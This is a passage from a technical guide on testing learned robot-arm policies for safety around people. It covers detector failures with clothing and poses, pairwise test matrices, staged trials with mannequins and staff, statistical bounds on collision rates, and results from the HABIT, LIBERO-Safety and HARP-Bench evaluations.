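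The cars hit the mannequin in 59 percent of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V slowed for plain black or white clothes when the street lights were on, but it never slowed for the reflective jacket or the strips. The Mazda CX-5 cut its speed by an average of 84 percent for black clothes at 20 lux, but when the researchers added strips to the same clothes, it did not slow at any light level. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every trial except one in which the mannequin wore the strips.

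Strips on the wrists and ankles help human drivers because they make the motion of a walking body visible. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have detected separate pieces instead of a person. They also point out that road crews wear strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which might preserve the outline, but they did not test this. The experiment used three cars and at most three trials per condition in each crossing direction, too few to show how common the fault is. It does show that one garment can stop a braking system from responding when it otherwise would.

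An average can hide failures with particular clothing. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) cites earlier research in which pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27 percent. Newer systems still have this problem, judging by 2025 tests by the American motoring association AAA, which AASHTO Journal's *AAA* summarizes. The cars avoided the pedestrian at night in 60 percent of cases, up from zero in 2019. When the pedestrian wore high-visibility clothing, the results ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

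Bright colours can make people harder to detect in daylight too. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had difficulty detecting people in bright yellow. Its training data apparently included no rain or construction zones, so it had few chances to learn that a yellow shape could be a person in a raincoat. This is the false-cue problem from the previous section, but here a yellow vest makes its wearer harder to detect.

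*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard vehicle that detects people by using a laser scanner to find the reflective strips on their high-visibility vests. This worked well within four metres. It can't work when something hides the strips, and it may fail if the vest reflects too little light or the person isn't wearing one. Tests should therefore include at least a person wearing the vest normally, a person whose vest is half hidden behind a load, and a person without a vest.

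The case for testing hooded coveralls, welding masks, cleanroom suits and mascot suits is inferred from how they change the camera image. A cleanroom suit hides hair, skin and the shape of the neck. A welding mask puts a dark plate where the face should be, and the welding arc can disrupt the camera's exposure. A winter coat widens the body and thickens the arms, and a mascot suit changes the body's proportions completely. The background can make a person in any of these harder to detect. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides, shows a detector that missed a person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. Tests should therefore place a dark coverall in front of the darkest machine on the site and a white suit in front of a white wall.

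People can also deceive detectors on purpose, as researchers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas have done. Deliberate deception is a security matter and needs its own tests.

### How far this applies to VLA policies

A VLA policy has no person detector, so a detector's miss rate can't be converted into a collision rate. The orchard cameras filmed people from many metres away, while a person's sleeve may fill half the image from a robot arm's camera.

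Both kinds of system use a network that learned from photographs, and networks that learn from similar photographs tend to fail on similar ones. Alcorn and colleagues found that more than 99 percent of the odd poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other classifiers trained on the same images, and 75.5 percent fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on different images. The encoder in a current VLA policy has processed far more images than any of these networks, so the overlap may be smaller now. But an outline that several networks fail to recognize would probably cause at least some difficulty for another.

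The policy could do better than a detector because it doesn't have to classify something as a person before reacting. A car's braking system acts only above a certain confidence, since braking for every shadow would be dangerous. A policy has no such threshold. If it has learned to pull back from anything that moves into its space, it would still pull back from a worker whom a detector would label as a sack of flour. Song and colleagues' policy did much the same with unfamiliar clothing colours.

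A VLA policy could also do worse than the detectors in the orchard study. Each detector was trained on 38,152 images with a box drawn around a person, yet most of them did badly on people lying down. Most VLA policies have had no such training. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) suggests that a model given a task may also leave out hazards it would otherwise report. In driving, for example, a model set to follow the lane and the car ahead may underreport everything else. If the same holds for robots, the instruction to sort cans could make the policy less responsive to the person beside the cans.

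Vision-language models, the part of a VLA policy that should recognize people best, have trouble judging danger from a robot's point of view. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) collected 1,243 images from a mobile robot's camera and labelled each with one of four danger levels based on how close people were. They tested three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a local computer. Without extra training, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.23 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, while random guessing scores 0.25.

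For the most dangerous images, where a person was within the robot's close personal space, Qwen recognized the danger about 40 percent of the time and the other two models less than 3 percent. A longer prompt and some extra training raised Qwen's rate to 79 percent but also caused many false alarms. Rudas and Kuzmenko also had the models draw a box around the person. Qwen's boxes overlapped the person about equally well when it recognized the high danger (0.488 on a scale from 0 to 1) and when it didn't (0.464), so it could often find the person and still misjudge the danger.

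Larger models may well do better. The researchers set the danger levels by eye instead of measuring distances, and used only 200 images for the extra training. They also didn't vary poses or clothing systematically. But their result fits the gap described earlier between recognizing a person and responding safely.

Faults may also be harder to fix. When a detector misses people in yellow, engineers can add pictures of people in yellow to the training data and count the misses again. Koopman warns that this may not work for end-to-end systems, which learn to turn images directly into driving. He cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo teach its robotaxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that it can be very hard to work out which training data would change an unwanted behavior in such a system.

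Detectors are still useful for deciding what to test first. A team can photograph each pose and outfit through the robot's own cameras and run two or three detectors on the pictures. If they all miss a kneeling worker in a cleanroom suit, the team should test that combination first. If they all find the worker, the team still has to test the combination, because it has learned very little about the robot.

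### A worked test matrix

Suppose the site survey produces the following list. The numbers in front of the values are for the plan further down.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Pose | 0 standing, 1 kneeling, 2 bent over, 3 lying under equipment, 4 on a ladder, 5 in a wheelchair, 6 carrying a load, 7 only an arm in view |
| Outfit | 0 ordinary work clothes, 1 high-visibility vest, 2 dark clothes with reflective strips, 3 hooded coverall, 4 welding mask and jacket, 5 cleanroom suit, 6 winter coat, 7 mascot suit |
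| Speed | 0 still, 1 slow, 2 fast |
| Lighting | 0 normal, 1 dim, 2 glare |

Testers can define "fast" using the limits that Kurzidem and colleagues set for walking and for arm movement. The person under the equipment moves only an arm, so only the arm limit applies.

Testing each of the 8 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 576 combinations 20 times requires 11,520 trials. If a trial takes two minutes, the tests will take 384 hours of both robot and participant time.

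Pairwise testing is the usual way to shrink such a plan. It requires every pair of values to occur together at least once: every pose with every outfit, every outfit with every lighting level, and so on. The plan can't have fewer than 64 combinations, because there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of pose and outfit and each combination contains only one of them. Sixty-four is also enough. Let *p* be the number of the pose and *o* the number of the outfit, and choose the other two values for each pair by this rule:

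speed = remainder of (*p* + *o*) ÷ 3

lighting = remainder of (*p* + 2*o*) ÷ 3

A kneeling worker (1) in a hooded coverall (3) gets speed 1 and lighting 1, which means the worker moves slowly in dim light. At 20 trials per combination, the plan needs 1,280 trials, or about 43 hours. The team can drop any combination the site rules out, but should check that the remaining combinations still contain all the other pairs.

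The plan tests each pair of pose and outfit at only one of three lighting levels, so it leaves out two thirds of the combinations of pose, outfit and lighting. For example, it never puts the kneeling worker in the hooded coverall under glare, so it would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 192 runs, or 3,840 trials.

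Such failures are plausible. In Kidd and Spivey's experiment, brighter street lights made a large difference to the Mazda when the mannequin wore black and hardly any when it wore white, so the effect of lighting depended on clothing. Koopman's essay gives an example made up of ordinary elements, in which a person has one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go, but if the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign.

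A team with time for about 1,280 trials could instead run all 576 combinations twice (1,152 trials). This is better at finding failures that happen every time, like the Honda's response to reflective strips, but worse at finding occasional ones. If the robot hits the person in 5 percent of trials with some combination, 20 trials have a 64 percent chance of showing at least one collision, while two trials have a 10 percent chance. It makes sense to run every combination twice with a dummy, then run at least 20 trials on each one that led to contact, a near miss or no reaction. Even 20 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as about one in seven, at the 95 percent confidence level.

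The table leaves out the background, the direction the person faces and the state of the lens, so this plan doesn't test them. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) simulated haze and poor focus and found cases where perception performance collapsed after changes that a human could barely detect. Testers at sites with steam, dust or greasy fingers should repeat some of the runs with a dirty lens.

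A fixed list also encourages developers to train for it. Kidd and Spivey worry that the standard mannequins in car tests may encourage systems that recognize the mannequin better than they recognize people. The site should keep a few outfits secret from the supplier and replace them once the supplier learns what they are.

How long a site must keep adding to the list depends on how many kinds of surprise there are and how rare each one is. Koopman's slides compare two self-driving fleets that both meet one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, so engineers can fix nearly all of them. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each very rare. The same billion miles reveals only 1 percent of them, and fixing those improves the rate to just one surprise per 1.01 million miles. A site can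 get some idea of which case it is in by logging the person's pose and clothing in every near miss. If the same few combinations recur, the list is nearly complete. If almost every near miss involves a new combination, adding rows to the table won't cover enough of those that remain.

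## Testing with real people

Testing the matrix of poses, outfits, speeds and lighting with real people is risky because nobody knows beforehand whether the robot will avoid them. A site should therefore run the matrix in three stages, first with mannequins and padded props, then with trained staff beside a slowed robot with an emergency stop in reach, and finally with a wider range of people at working speed. A combination that leads to contact in one stage should stay out of the next until someone has found and fixed the cause.

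### Mannequins and padded props

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLA policies carry out dangerous instructions, such as handing a knife to a baby. Some of the trials used a real Franka Panda arm running π0, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby, a power strip disconnected from the mains, and an unlit cigarette. A supervisor watched every trial with an emergency stop within reach. Although the policy had trained only on harmless tasks, it gave the mannequin a dangerous object in 82 of 100 trials, nearly as often as it completed the harmless handovers (89 percent).

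The same approach works for a robot that should keep clear of people. Testers can dress a mannequin in each outfit and pose it kneeling, bent over or lying under the equipment. To test reaching movements, someone behind a barrier can push a padded arm on a pole into the workspace, dressed in the right sleeve and glove. Testers should measure how hard the robot hits with a force sensor under the padding, not with a volunteer.

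A robot that hits a mannequin has failed, but one that avoids it may still hit a person, because people shift their weight, turn their heads and snatch their hands back, and any of these movements could change what the policy does. Chen and colleagues argue that their substitutes keep the visual meaning that drives the policy's behavior. That is plausible when a doll has to look like a baby, but less certain when the policy may respond mainly to motion. A site can safely check part of this by recording a mannequin and an employee in the same clothes and pose through the robot's cameras, then comparing the policy's commands for each.

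### Trained staff beside a slowed robot

Reduced speed gives the supervisor time to use the emergency stop. If the supervisor needs half a second to notice trouble and press the button, an arm moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres before the brakes engage, while an arm moving at a tenth of that speed travels 5 centimetres.

Results from a slowed robot may not hold at full speed. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, changing the control rate alters the system under evaluation. The policy learned from recordings in which people and robot arms moved at certain relative speeds. If the robot runs at a fifth of its normal speed and the person doesn't slow down, the person moves five times as far while the arm covers the same stretch of its path. The policy could do worse because these images are unfamiliar, or better because it has more time. Slow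 trials can catch serious failures at lower risk, but the team has to repeat the successful ones at each higher speed.

The robot's force and speed limits should stay on during these trials, as should any separate system that stops it when someone comes too close. If that system stops the robot before the policy reacts, the trial has tested the stopping system rather than the policy, and the log should record this.

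Song and colleagues took precautions during the HABIT recordings that also suit a factory test. An emergency-stop button was always available, and every session began with a briefing on safe distances. Participants worked for 45 minutes and then rested for 15. They had a written guarantee that they could stop at any time and that refusing would not affect their performance reviews. They could also raise concerns with an ethics reviewer outside their reporting line. These last protections matter because the participants were employees, who may find it hard to refuse their employer.

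Their dress code restricted loose accessories. This is sensible, because a scarf, a lanyard or the floppy sleeve of a mascot suit can catch in a gripper, but it also excludes some of the clothing that a site most needs to test. The site should test such items only on the mannequin. If people will wear them near the robot in daily work, the site has to either ban them there or use a safeguard that keeps the wearer out of the robot's reach.

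### The full matrix

In the last stage, the robot runs at working speed and the participants include people who are unfamiliar with it. Staff who have spent weeks beside a robot learn to predict its movements and stay out of its way, often without noticing, which can make the robot seem safer than it is. Newcomers should get the same safety briefing as staff but no coaching on how the robot usually moves.

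Participants should also not know which version of the policy is running. Someone who has heard that the robot is running an older, clumsier version will probably reach more carefully. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of training and testing methods for robot hands, describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that runs 50 trials on real hardware for each task, policy and condition. The evaluators don't know which policy they are watching, and the team randomizes the order of the policies within each starting arrangement.

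### What to count

The team should write down its definitions, including what counts as a close call, before the first trial so that nobody has to decide this after an incident.

| Term | Definition | Decide in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | One run of the task from a set starting arrangement until it ends or time runs out | Whether the trial continues after a dropped object |
| Conflict event | A person's arm or body enters the space in which the robot is acting | How large that space is, and when two quick reaches count as one event |
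| Yield rate | Conflict events in which the robot moves out of the person's way, divided by all conflict events | How far the robot must move, and how soon |
| Collision | Contact between the robot and the person, or between the robot and something the person is holding | Whether the planned touch of a handover is exempt |

The definition of a collision follows Song and colleagues, who count contact with objects in the person's hands as a safety failure. A robot that knocks a box cutter out of someone's grip could easily have hurt someone, even if it didn't.

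A robot that pauses in the person's path has not yielded, so testers should record pauses separately from yields. Counting pauses as yields would have given a perfect score to the operators who paused in HABIT's early recordings, even though the policy trained on those recordings often collided with the person.

The results table should also have a column for emergency stops. When a supervisor stops the arm ten centimetres from someone's head, no collision is recorded, so an attentive supervisor makes the policy look safer than it is. The cautious solution is to calculate the collision rate twice, once with only the actual collisions and once counting every emergency stop as a collision too.

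The number of collisions has to be reported with the number of conflicts, because a robot can avoid hitting people simply by failing at its task, for example by never reaching the shared part of the table. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with dangerous tasks. In simulated trials of pushing an object into a power socket, a policy called NORA completed the act in 34 percent of trials and another called VLA-Adapter in 36 percent. NORA's slightly lower rate reflects clumsiness at the last step rather than greater safety, since it reached the point just before completion in 62 percent of trials, against 46 percent for VLA-Adapter.

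Chen and colleagues had an experimenter sort their real-robot trials from video into four groups: completed, started and stalled, partly completed, and never engaged. A test with people could similarly sort every conflict by whether the robot yielded, paused in the person's path, carried on and missed, or made contact. "Carried on and missed" is the group to worry about, because the outcome depended on the person. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend this sort of reporting for robot experiments in general, including the test conditions, several measures, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures, rather than a success rate alone.

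### How the HABIT study worked

Much of what is known about VLA policies beside real people comes from HABIT, which Song and colleagues published in June 2026. Its 10,563 episodes total 164 hours, an average of a little under a minute each. A person stands across a table from two Franka arms, which an operator controls remotely. *HARP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from November, covers 37 tasks around active humans, but they are simulated avatars.

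The 60 tasks are divided equally among three roles. In Collaborator tasks, the person and the robot handle things together, for example when the person lifts objects off a shelf so the robot can dust it. In Coworker tasks, they do separate jobs at the same table. In Supervisor tasks, the person points and the robot carries out the request.

The recording rules mattered as much as having a person present. The person and the robot's operator both knew each task's script, so the operator could easily have started the next step from memory before the person gave a cue. Song and colleagues therefore required each participant to act only after seeing what the other did, and banned any signal that the cameras couldn't record. When a collision was about to happen, the operator had to pull the robot's arms back decisively instead of finishing the motion. The person varied their speed between episodes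 and changed the colour of their clothes.

To find out what this data added, Song and colleagues trained two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on six of the tasks, two for each role. They trained one version of each model on HABIT and another on recordings of the same tasks, made by the same operator in the same place but with nobody across the table. The training sets averaged 200 episodes, and both versions of a model were trained for the same number of steps. The Collaborator tasks had no version without a person, since a robot can't do a handover alone.

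Each combination of task, model and training data then got 20 trials with a person. In Waste Sorting, one of the Coworker tasks, the robot picks out cans while the person picks out bottles. The test used five arrangements of the objects, and the person picked things up in four set orders for each arrangement. The trials are comparable because the person makes the same reaches with every policy, but they are narrower than real work, where people don't usually follow a set order.

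Both models did better after training with people, and the gain was largest in the Coworker tasks, where the robot's arms and the person's hands can get in each other's way. Collisions were the typical failure in those tasks, and HABIT training reduced them substantially. π0.5 also improved in the Supervisor task Food Storage. Song and colleagues attribute this to the pointing gesture that helps the robot choose between four containers. GR00T succeeded less often than π0.5 throughout but benefited in the same way.

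However, the comparison changes two things at once, the presence of a person and the operator's demonstrations of how to get out of the way. The early recordings, in which operators paused, included a person but no retreats, and they didn't produce a safe policy. Song and colleagues therefore credit the whole recording protocol, not human presence alone. A supplier who tells a buyer that its training data include people should also be able to say what the operators did when a person got in the way, and show some of the recordings.

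### Unfamiliar clothes and bodies

Song and colleagues then repeated the tests with clothing colours absent from the task's training data, such as sky blue and orange in Waste Sorting, using ten trials per colour. In a separate test, people with unfamiliar body shapes did the tasks wearing familiar colours. The table gives π0.5's total results across all six tasks.

| Condition | Successful trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
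|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar person and clothing | 91 of 120 | 75.8% | 67–83% |
| Unseen clothing colours | 78 of 120 | 65.0% | 56–73% |
| Unseen body shapes | 77 of 120 | 64.2% | 55–72% |

To succeed in these tests, the robot must finish every step, follow the order or gesture, and touch neither the person nor anything the person is holding. Failed manipulation caused most of the 11- or 12-point drop in success, and new body shapes also led to more pointing errors. Yielding stayed largely stable in both tests, so the drop doesn't mean that the robot hit people that much more often.

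In a further test with two people at the table, the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts.

These results are encouraging for a robot that will meet someone in a new shirt, but they don't apply much more widely. The recordings came from one site and ten operators. The body-shape test involved three people: one of 162 centimetres and 57 kilograms, one of 180 centimetres and 77 kilograms, and one of 170 centimetres and 120 kilograms. One of the three was familiar to the policy in each task, and the other two did ten trials each. Nobody wore a costume, crouched, lay down or sat in a wheelchair. An orange shirt doesn't change a person's outline, so stable yielding to people in orange shirts is little evidence that a robot would yield to someone in a hooded coverall.

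### Is the drop real?

Song and colleagues report no error bars. They explain that they chose trials to cover representative arrangements, and that running enough trials to estimate variation formally would take an impractical amount of physical effort. Leaving out error bars is common in robotics, but anyone making decisions from the numbers needs some idea of how much chance could have affected them. The intervals in the table above and the calculations from here on are derived from their counts and do not appear in their paper.

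The intervals use the Wilson formula. If *k* of *n* trials succeed, *p* = *k*/*n*, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the two ends of the interval are

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Small samples give very wide intervals for a robot's success rate. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, even zero successes in ten trials leave an upper limit of 28 percent. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives a margin of about plus or minus 30 percentage points for ten trials when the success rate is near one half, and about 10 points for a hundred trials. With HABIT's 20 trials per task, the margin near one half is about 22 points. A drop from 15 successes to 13 in a single task is therefore very weak evidence of a real change, so it makes sense to pool the six tasks.

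To compare two pooled rates, a tester divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Here *p* is the success rate of both groups combined. For clothing, *p*₁ is 0.758, *p*₂ is 0.650, and *p* is 169/240, or 0.704. The difference is 0.108 and the denominator is 0.059, so *z* is 1.84, below the usual threshold of 1.96. If unseen colours had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time. For body shape, *z* is 1.97 and the corresponding probability is just under 5 percent.

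The body-shape result is significant by the usual test and the clothing result isn't, but they differ by only one trial, 77 successes against 78. That is too small a difference to show that body shape matters and clothing colour is harmless. Making two comparisons also calls for a stricter threshold for each, 2.24 under the common Bonferroni correction, and neither result reaches it. The data are compatible with anything from a 1-point gain to a 22-point loss from unseen colours.

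Given these odds, a site can reasonably assume that unfamiliar clothing makes the robot worse at its task, and plan for more dropped objects and repeated grasps near people's hands. The usual threshold for statistical significance is meant to keep researchers from reporting effects that don't exist. For someone approving a robot, overlooking a real drop in performance is the more serious mistake.

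Settling the question would take many more trials. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. By the same method, detecting a drop from 76 to 65 percent takes about 275 trials per group. With 120, HABIT had slightly less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a drop of that size.

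However, pooling treats 20 trials of dusting a shelf and 20 of serving donuts as interchangeable. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on robot memory, acknowledges this assumption in its own pooled results. A drop in only one task, such as the extra pointing errors, is diluted in the average. The team can see from the pooled figure that something got worse, but has to look at the separate tasks to find out what.

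### No collisions in 92 conflicts

The most important safety result is that the π0.5 policy trained on HABIT never hit the person in the two Coworker tasks, despite 43 conflicts in one and 49 in the other. These counts can only put an upper limit on the true collision rate.

Suppose the robot collides with probability *p* in each conflict, and each conflict is independent of the others. It gets through 92 of them without a collision with probability (1 − *p*)⁹². The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

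(1 − *p*)⁹² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/92) ≈ 0.032

The result is therefore compatible with a collision rate of up to 3.2 percent. Dividing three by the number of conflicts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, 3/92 or about 3.3 percent.

Some papers calculate a slightly different bound. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a lower limit of 83.2 percent on the success rate, or a failure rate of up to 16.8 percent, while the formula above gives 13.9 percent. The results differ because the survey splits the 5 percent between an upper and a lower limit, and the formula applies all of it to one limit. Either method is fine, but a buyer comparing two suppliers should check that both used the same one.

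Whether 3.2 percent is good depends on how often conflicts occur. The HABIT recordings of Box Packaging, in which the person and the robot fill boxes in the middle of the table, contain 203 episodes totaling 2.73 hours. At about three conflicts per episode, that is roughly 220 conflicts an hour. If the robot hit the person in 3.2 percent of them, it would do so about seven times an hour.

That number is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. A perfect policy would also have produced 92 conflicts without a collision. Box Packaging is also an unusually crowded job, which Song and colleagues chose for its high overlap. In a workplace with two conflicts an hour, the same limit allows about one collision every 16 hours. Still, a supplier who advertises "zero collisions" based on 92 conflicts hasn't ruled out a collision rate that people near the robot would find unacceptable.

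| Conflicts without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate | Collisions still possible at 220 conflicts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 31 an hour |
| 92 | 3.2% | 7 an hour |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 an hour |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2 every 3 hours |
| 5,300 | 0.06% | 1 every 8 hours |

At this pace, the robot reaches 5,300 conflicts in 24 hours of work. In general, to show that it has fewer than one collision in a given period, the robot has to work for three times that period without one. If it has a single collision, the required time rises to about 4.7 times the period.

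Several features of the 92 conflicts make the bound too optimistic. In each trial, the count stops at the robot's first failure of any kind. If the robot dropped a can and then reached back for it while the person was also reaching, that conflict isn't counted. At the average rates for these two tasks, 40 trials would contain about 100 conflicts, so this rule probably excluded only a few, but those may have been the harder ones. A site should keep counting conflicts until the trial ends.

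The conflicts were also not independent. They came from 40 trials, with five arrangements of objects for each task, and the people and clothing were familiar to the policy. *Physical AI* warns that shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot trials similar. If a robot avoids a reaching hand once, it will probably avoid the same person's next reach from the same place, so the second success adds less information than the first.

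Statisticians often account for this by replacing the number of observations *n* with a smaller effective number:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the average number of conflicts per trial, and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes within a trial are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). HABIT had 92/40 = 2.3 conflicts per trial. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 92 conflicts count as about 56 independent conflicts, and the bound rises to 5.2 percent. If *ρ* is 1, they count as only 40, one per trial, and the bound is 7.2 percent, or about 16 collisions an hour in Box Packaging. Nobody can estimate *ρ* from these data, because every outcome was the same.

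The upper bound grows quickly once collisions occur. In the test with two people at the table, there were two collisions in 46 conflicts, a rate of 4.3 percent with an upper bound of 13 percent, again assuming independence.

### Count people as well as trials

A claim that a robot is safe around unfamiliar people needs a sample of unfamiliar people, and repeated trials with the same person don't enlarge that sample. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes this point about unfamiliar objects, where the strength of the evidence depends on the number of objects tested rather than the number of attempts. The same reasoning should apply to people. If a robot has no problems with three new people, whether in 30 trials or 3,000, it could still have trouble with up to 63 percent of all people, by the formula above. To lower that limit to 10 percent, a team needs to test 29 people without a problem,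 and to lower it to 5 percent, 59 people.

(Even this assumes that the participants are a random sample of those who will come near the robot. Volunteers from the engineering department tend not to be.)

It's better to have many people do fewer trials each. One person could do all 20 trials of each of the 64 combinations in the pairwise plan, but if 20 people each do every combination once, the robot runs for the same time and every combination is tested on 20 different bodies. At two minutes per trial, each participant's 64 trials take a little over two hours, plus rest breaks and time to get in and out of a mascot suit.

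The team can then distinguish two kinds of failure that can produce the same number of collisions. Ten collisions spread evenly over 20 people suggest that the robot is a bit unreliable with everyone. If all ten involve the same person, this suggests that something about that person's build, clothing or way of moving causes the policy to fail, and that similar people face a higher risk than the average shows.

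It also helps to record the smallest distance between the robot and the person in every conflict, as well as whether they collided. Collisions are rare with a good policy, so counting them provides little information from most trials. If a policy usually leaves 20 centimetres but came within two centimetres of a kneeling worker three times, the distances would show a problem that a count of zero collisions would miss.

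*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a procedure for comparing robot policies with such measures, in which evaluators check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. This can save many trials, but it requires a statistical method designed for repeated checking. Checking an ordinary test after every trial and stopping at the first favorable result makes false conclusions much more likely. A collision with a person should end the trials for that combination at once, regardless of the statistics, because the team doesn't need a precise estimate of how often its robot hits people.

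No realistic amount of testing can show that collisions are very rare. To show that a robot averages fewer than one collision per 2,000-hour working year, testers would have to run it beside people for 6,000 hours without a collision, which is more than eight months of running day and night. Each time the supplier retrains the network, the count has to start again from zero, because the new version may respond differently to the same person.

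## Testing in simulation and generated video

Simulation lets testers include cases that are too dangerous to stage with real people, such as a robot arm striking a worker's head. They can also replay a worker's reach exactly with a different sleeve, which no participant can do, and repeat the whole test whenever the supplier retrains the network.

Simulation is also fast. In *HARP-Bench*, scenes with an animated person render at about 4.5 times real time on one NVIDIA A16 graphics card. A hundred such cards could render the 6,000 hours in the previous section's example in about 13 hours, not counting the policy's computation. But 6,000 simulated hours without a collision would be evidence about real people only to the extent that the simulator accurately reproduces bodies, clothing, contact and the way people react.

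### Unfamiliar hands

*LIBERO-Safety* contains 75 simulated tasks, 15 of which require a robot arm to work around a human hand holding an object. At the easiest level, the hand is still and the object is familiar. At the middle level, the hand moves in a line or a circle. At the hardest level, neither the objects nor the hand postures appear in the data used for fine-tuning, the final round of training on the benchmark's own tasks.

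The researchers fine-tuned eight VLA models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. A person chose a few key gripper positions for each task, and a motion planner computed the paths between them. A trial counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task without breaking a safety rule. Each model had 150 trials at each level (five tasks, ten trials per task and three training runs). The table gives the success rates of four of the models.

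| Model | Still hand, familiar object | Moving hand | Unseen objects and postures |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| π0 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

π0.5 did only four points worse with unseen objects and postures than at the easiest level. It would be convenient if this meant that the policy copes with unfamiliar hands, but the evidence is weak. The drop is from 83 successes to 77. Even if all the trials were independent, the data would be compatible with anything from a 15-point loss to a 7-point gain. The three training runs also varied by more than the drop, with standard deviations of 7.4 points at the easiest level and 6.1 at the hardest.

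Each level also has its own five tasks, so both the tasks and the hands differ between levels. π0.5 did slightly better with moving hands than with still ones, which suggests that the choice of tasks (or chance) matters at least as much as the level. OpenVLA-OFT, which had the best result at the easiest level, lost almost 19 points, so VLA models in general can't be expected to show only a small drop.

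Collision rates measure safety more directly. At the hardest level, π0.5 collided in 12.7 percent of trials after training on 50 demonstrations per task, and in 10.0 percent after training on 500. The difference, 19 collisions against 15, could easily be chance. OpenVLA-OFT improved more, from 20.0 to 11.7 percent. A conventional motion planner that received the exact positions of everything in the scene had no collisions, so the models' remaining collisions were avoidable.

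The content of the demonstrations seems to have mattered far more than their number. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on demonstrations without obstacles, π0.5 collided in 60.3 percent of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 64.0 percent. These averages may cover a different mix of tasks, so the exact difference is unreliable, but the gap is large. It fits the earlier argument that a policy trained in an empty workspace has not learned how to handle obstacles.

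About 39 percent of π0.5's trials at the hardest level ended with neither a success nor a collision. The researchers describe arms that halted, swung back and forth or ran out of time. These failures are harmless in the simulator, but an arm that stalls or swings beside a real person is in their way.

Two further experiments used objects on the table instead of hands. In one, when the researchers removed all the obstacles, π0.5 went straight to its target instead of taking the detour in its training data. This suggests that the detours were a response to the obstacles and not just a memorized motion. Testers could run the same check with a simulated person. In the other experiment, rearranging the objects raised π0.5's collision rate from 2.7 to 6.3 percent, while unfamiliar objects raised it only to 3.3 percent. There were few collisions, but the results are a reason to vary where a person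 stands as well as what the person is wearing.

None of this tests a whole body or any clothing. The test names can also mislead buyers. In the benchmark's separate group of Human-Robot Interaction tasks, π0.5 succeeded 83.3 percent of the time at the hardest level. That level rewords the instruction without changing the person, so the score is not evidence of how the model behaves around unfamiliar people.

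### Moving avatars

HARP-Bench puts a full-body animated person, or avatar, next to the robot. Its 37 tasks fall into four groups. In Cueing tasks, the avatar's behavior shows the robot what to do, for example by carrying a plate to a closed microwave. In Contribution tasks, the avatar does part of the job. In Interruption tasks, it picks up an object the robot needs, often just as the gripper approaches. In Co-presence tasks, it does unrelated work nearby. The movements come from recordings of real people, but a script controls when they happen.

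The researchers trained four policies on 300 demonstrations per task and tested each policy on 100 episodes per task, or 3,700 episodes per policy. π0 and SmolVLA are VLA models, while ACT and Diffusion Policy are imitation-learning methods without a vision-language model. The researchers compared these policies with two scripted programs that both receive the exact positions of the objects, though only one receives information about the avatar. Any contact with the avatar makes an episode a failure.

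| Controller | Success | Episodes with a collision | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm |
| Script with information about the avatar | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm |
| Script without it | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm |

π0 had the highest success rate, so a buyer who chose on that basis would pick it, but it hit the avatar twice as often as ACT. Episodes typically last 4 to 30 seconds, so one collision in five episodes is a very high rate.

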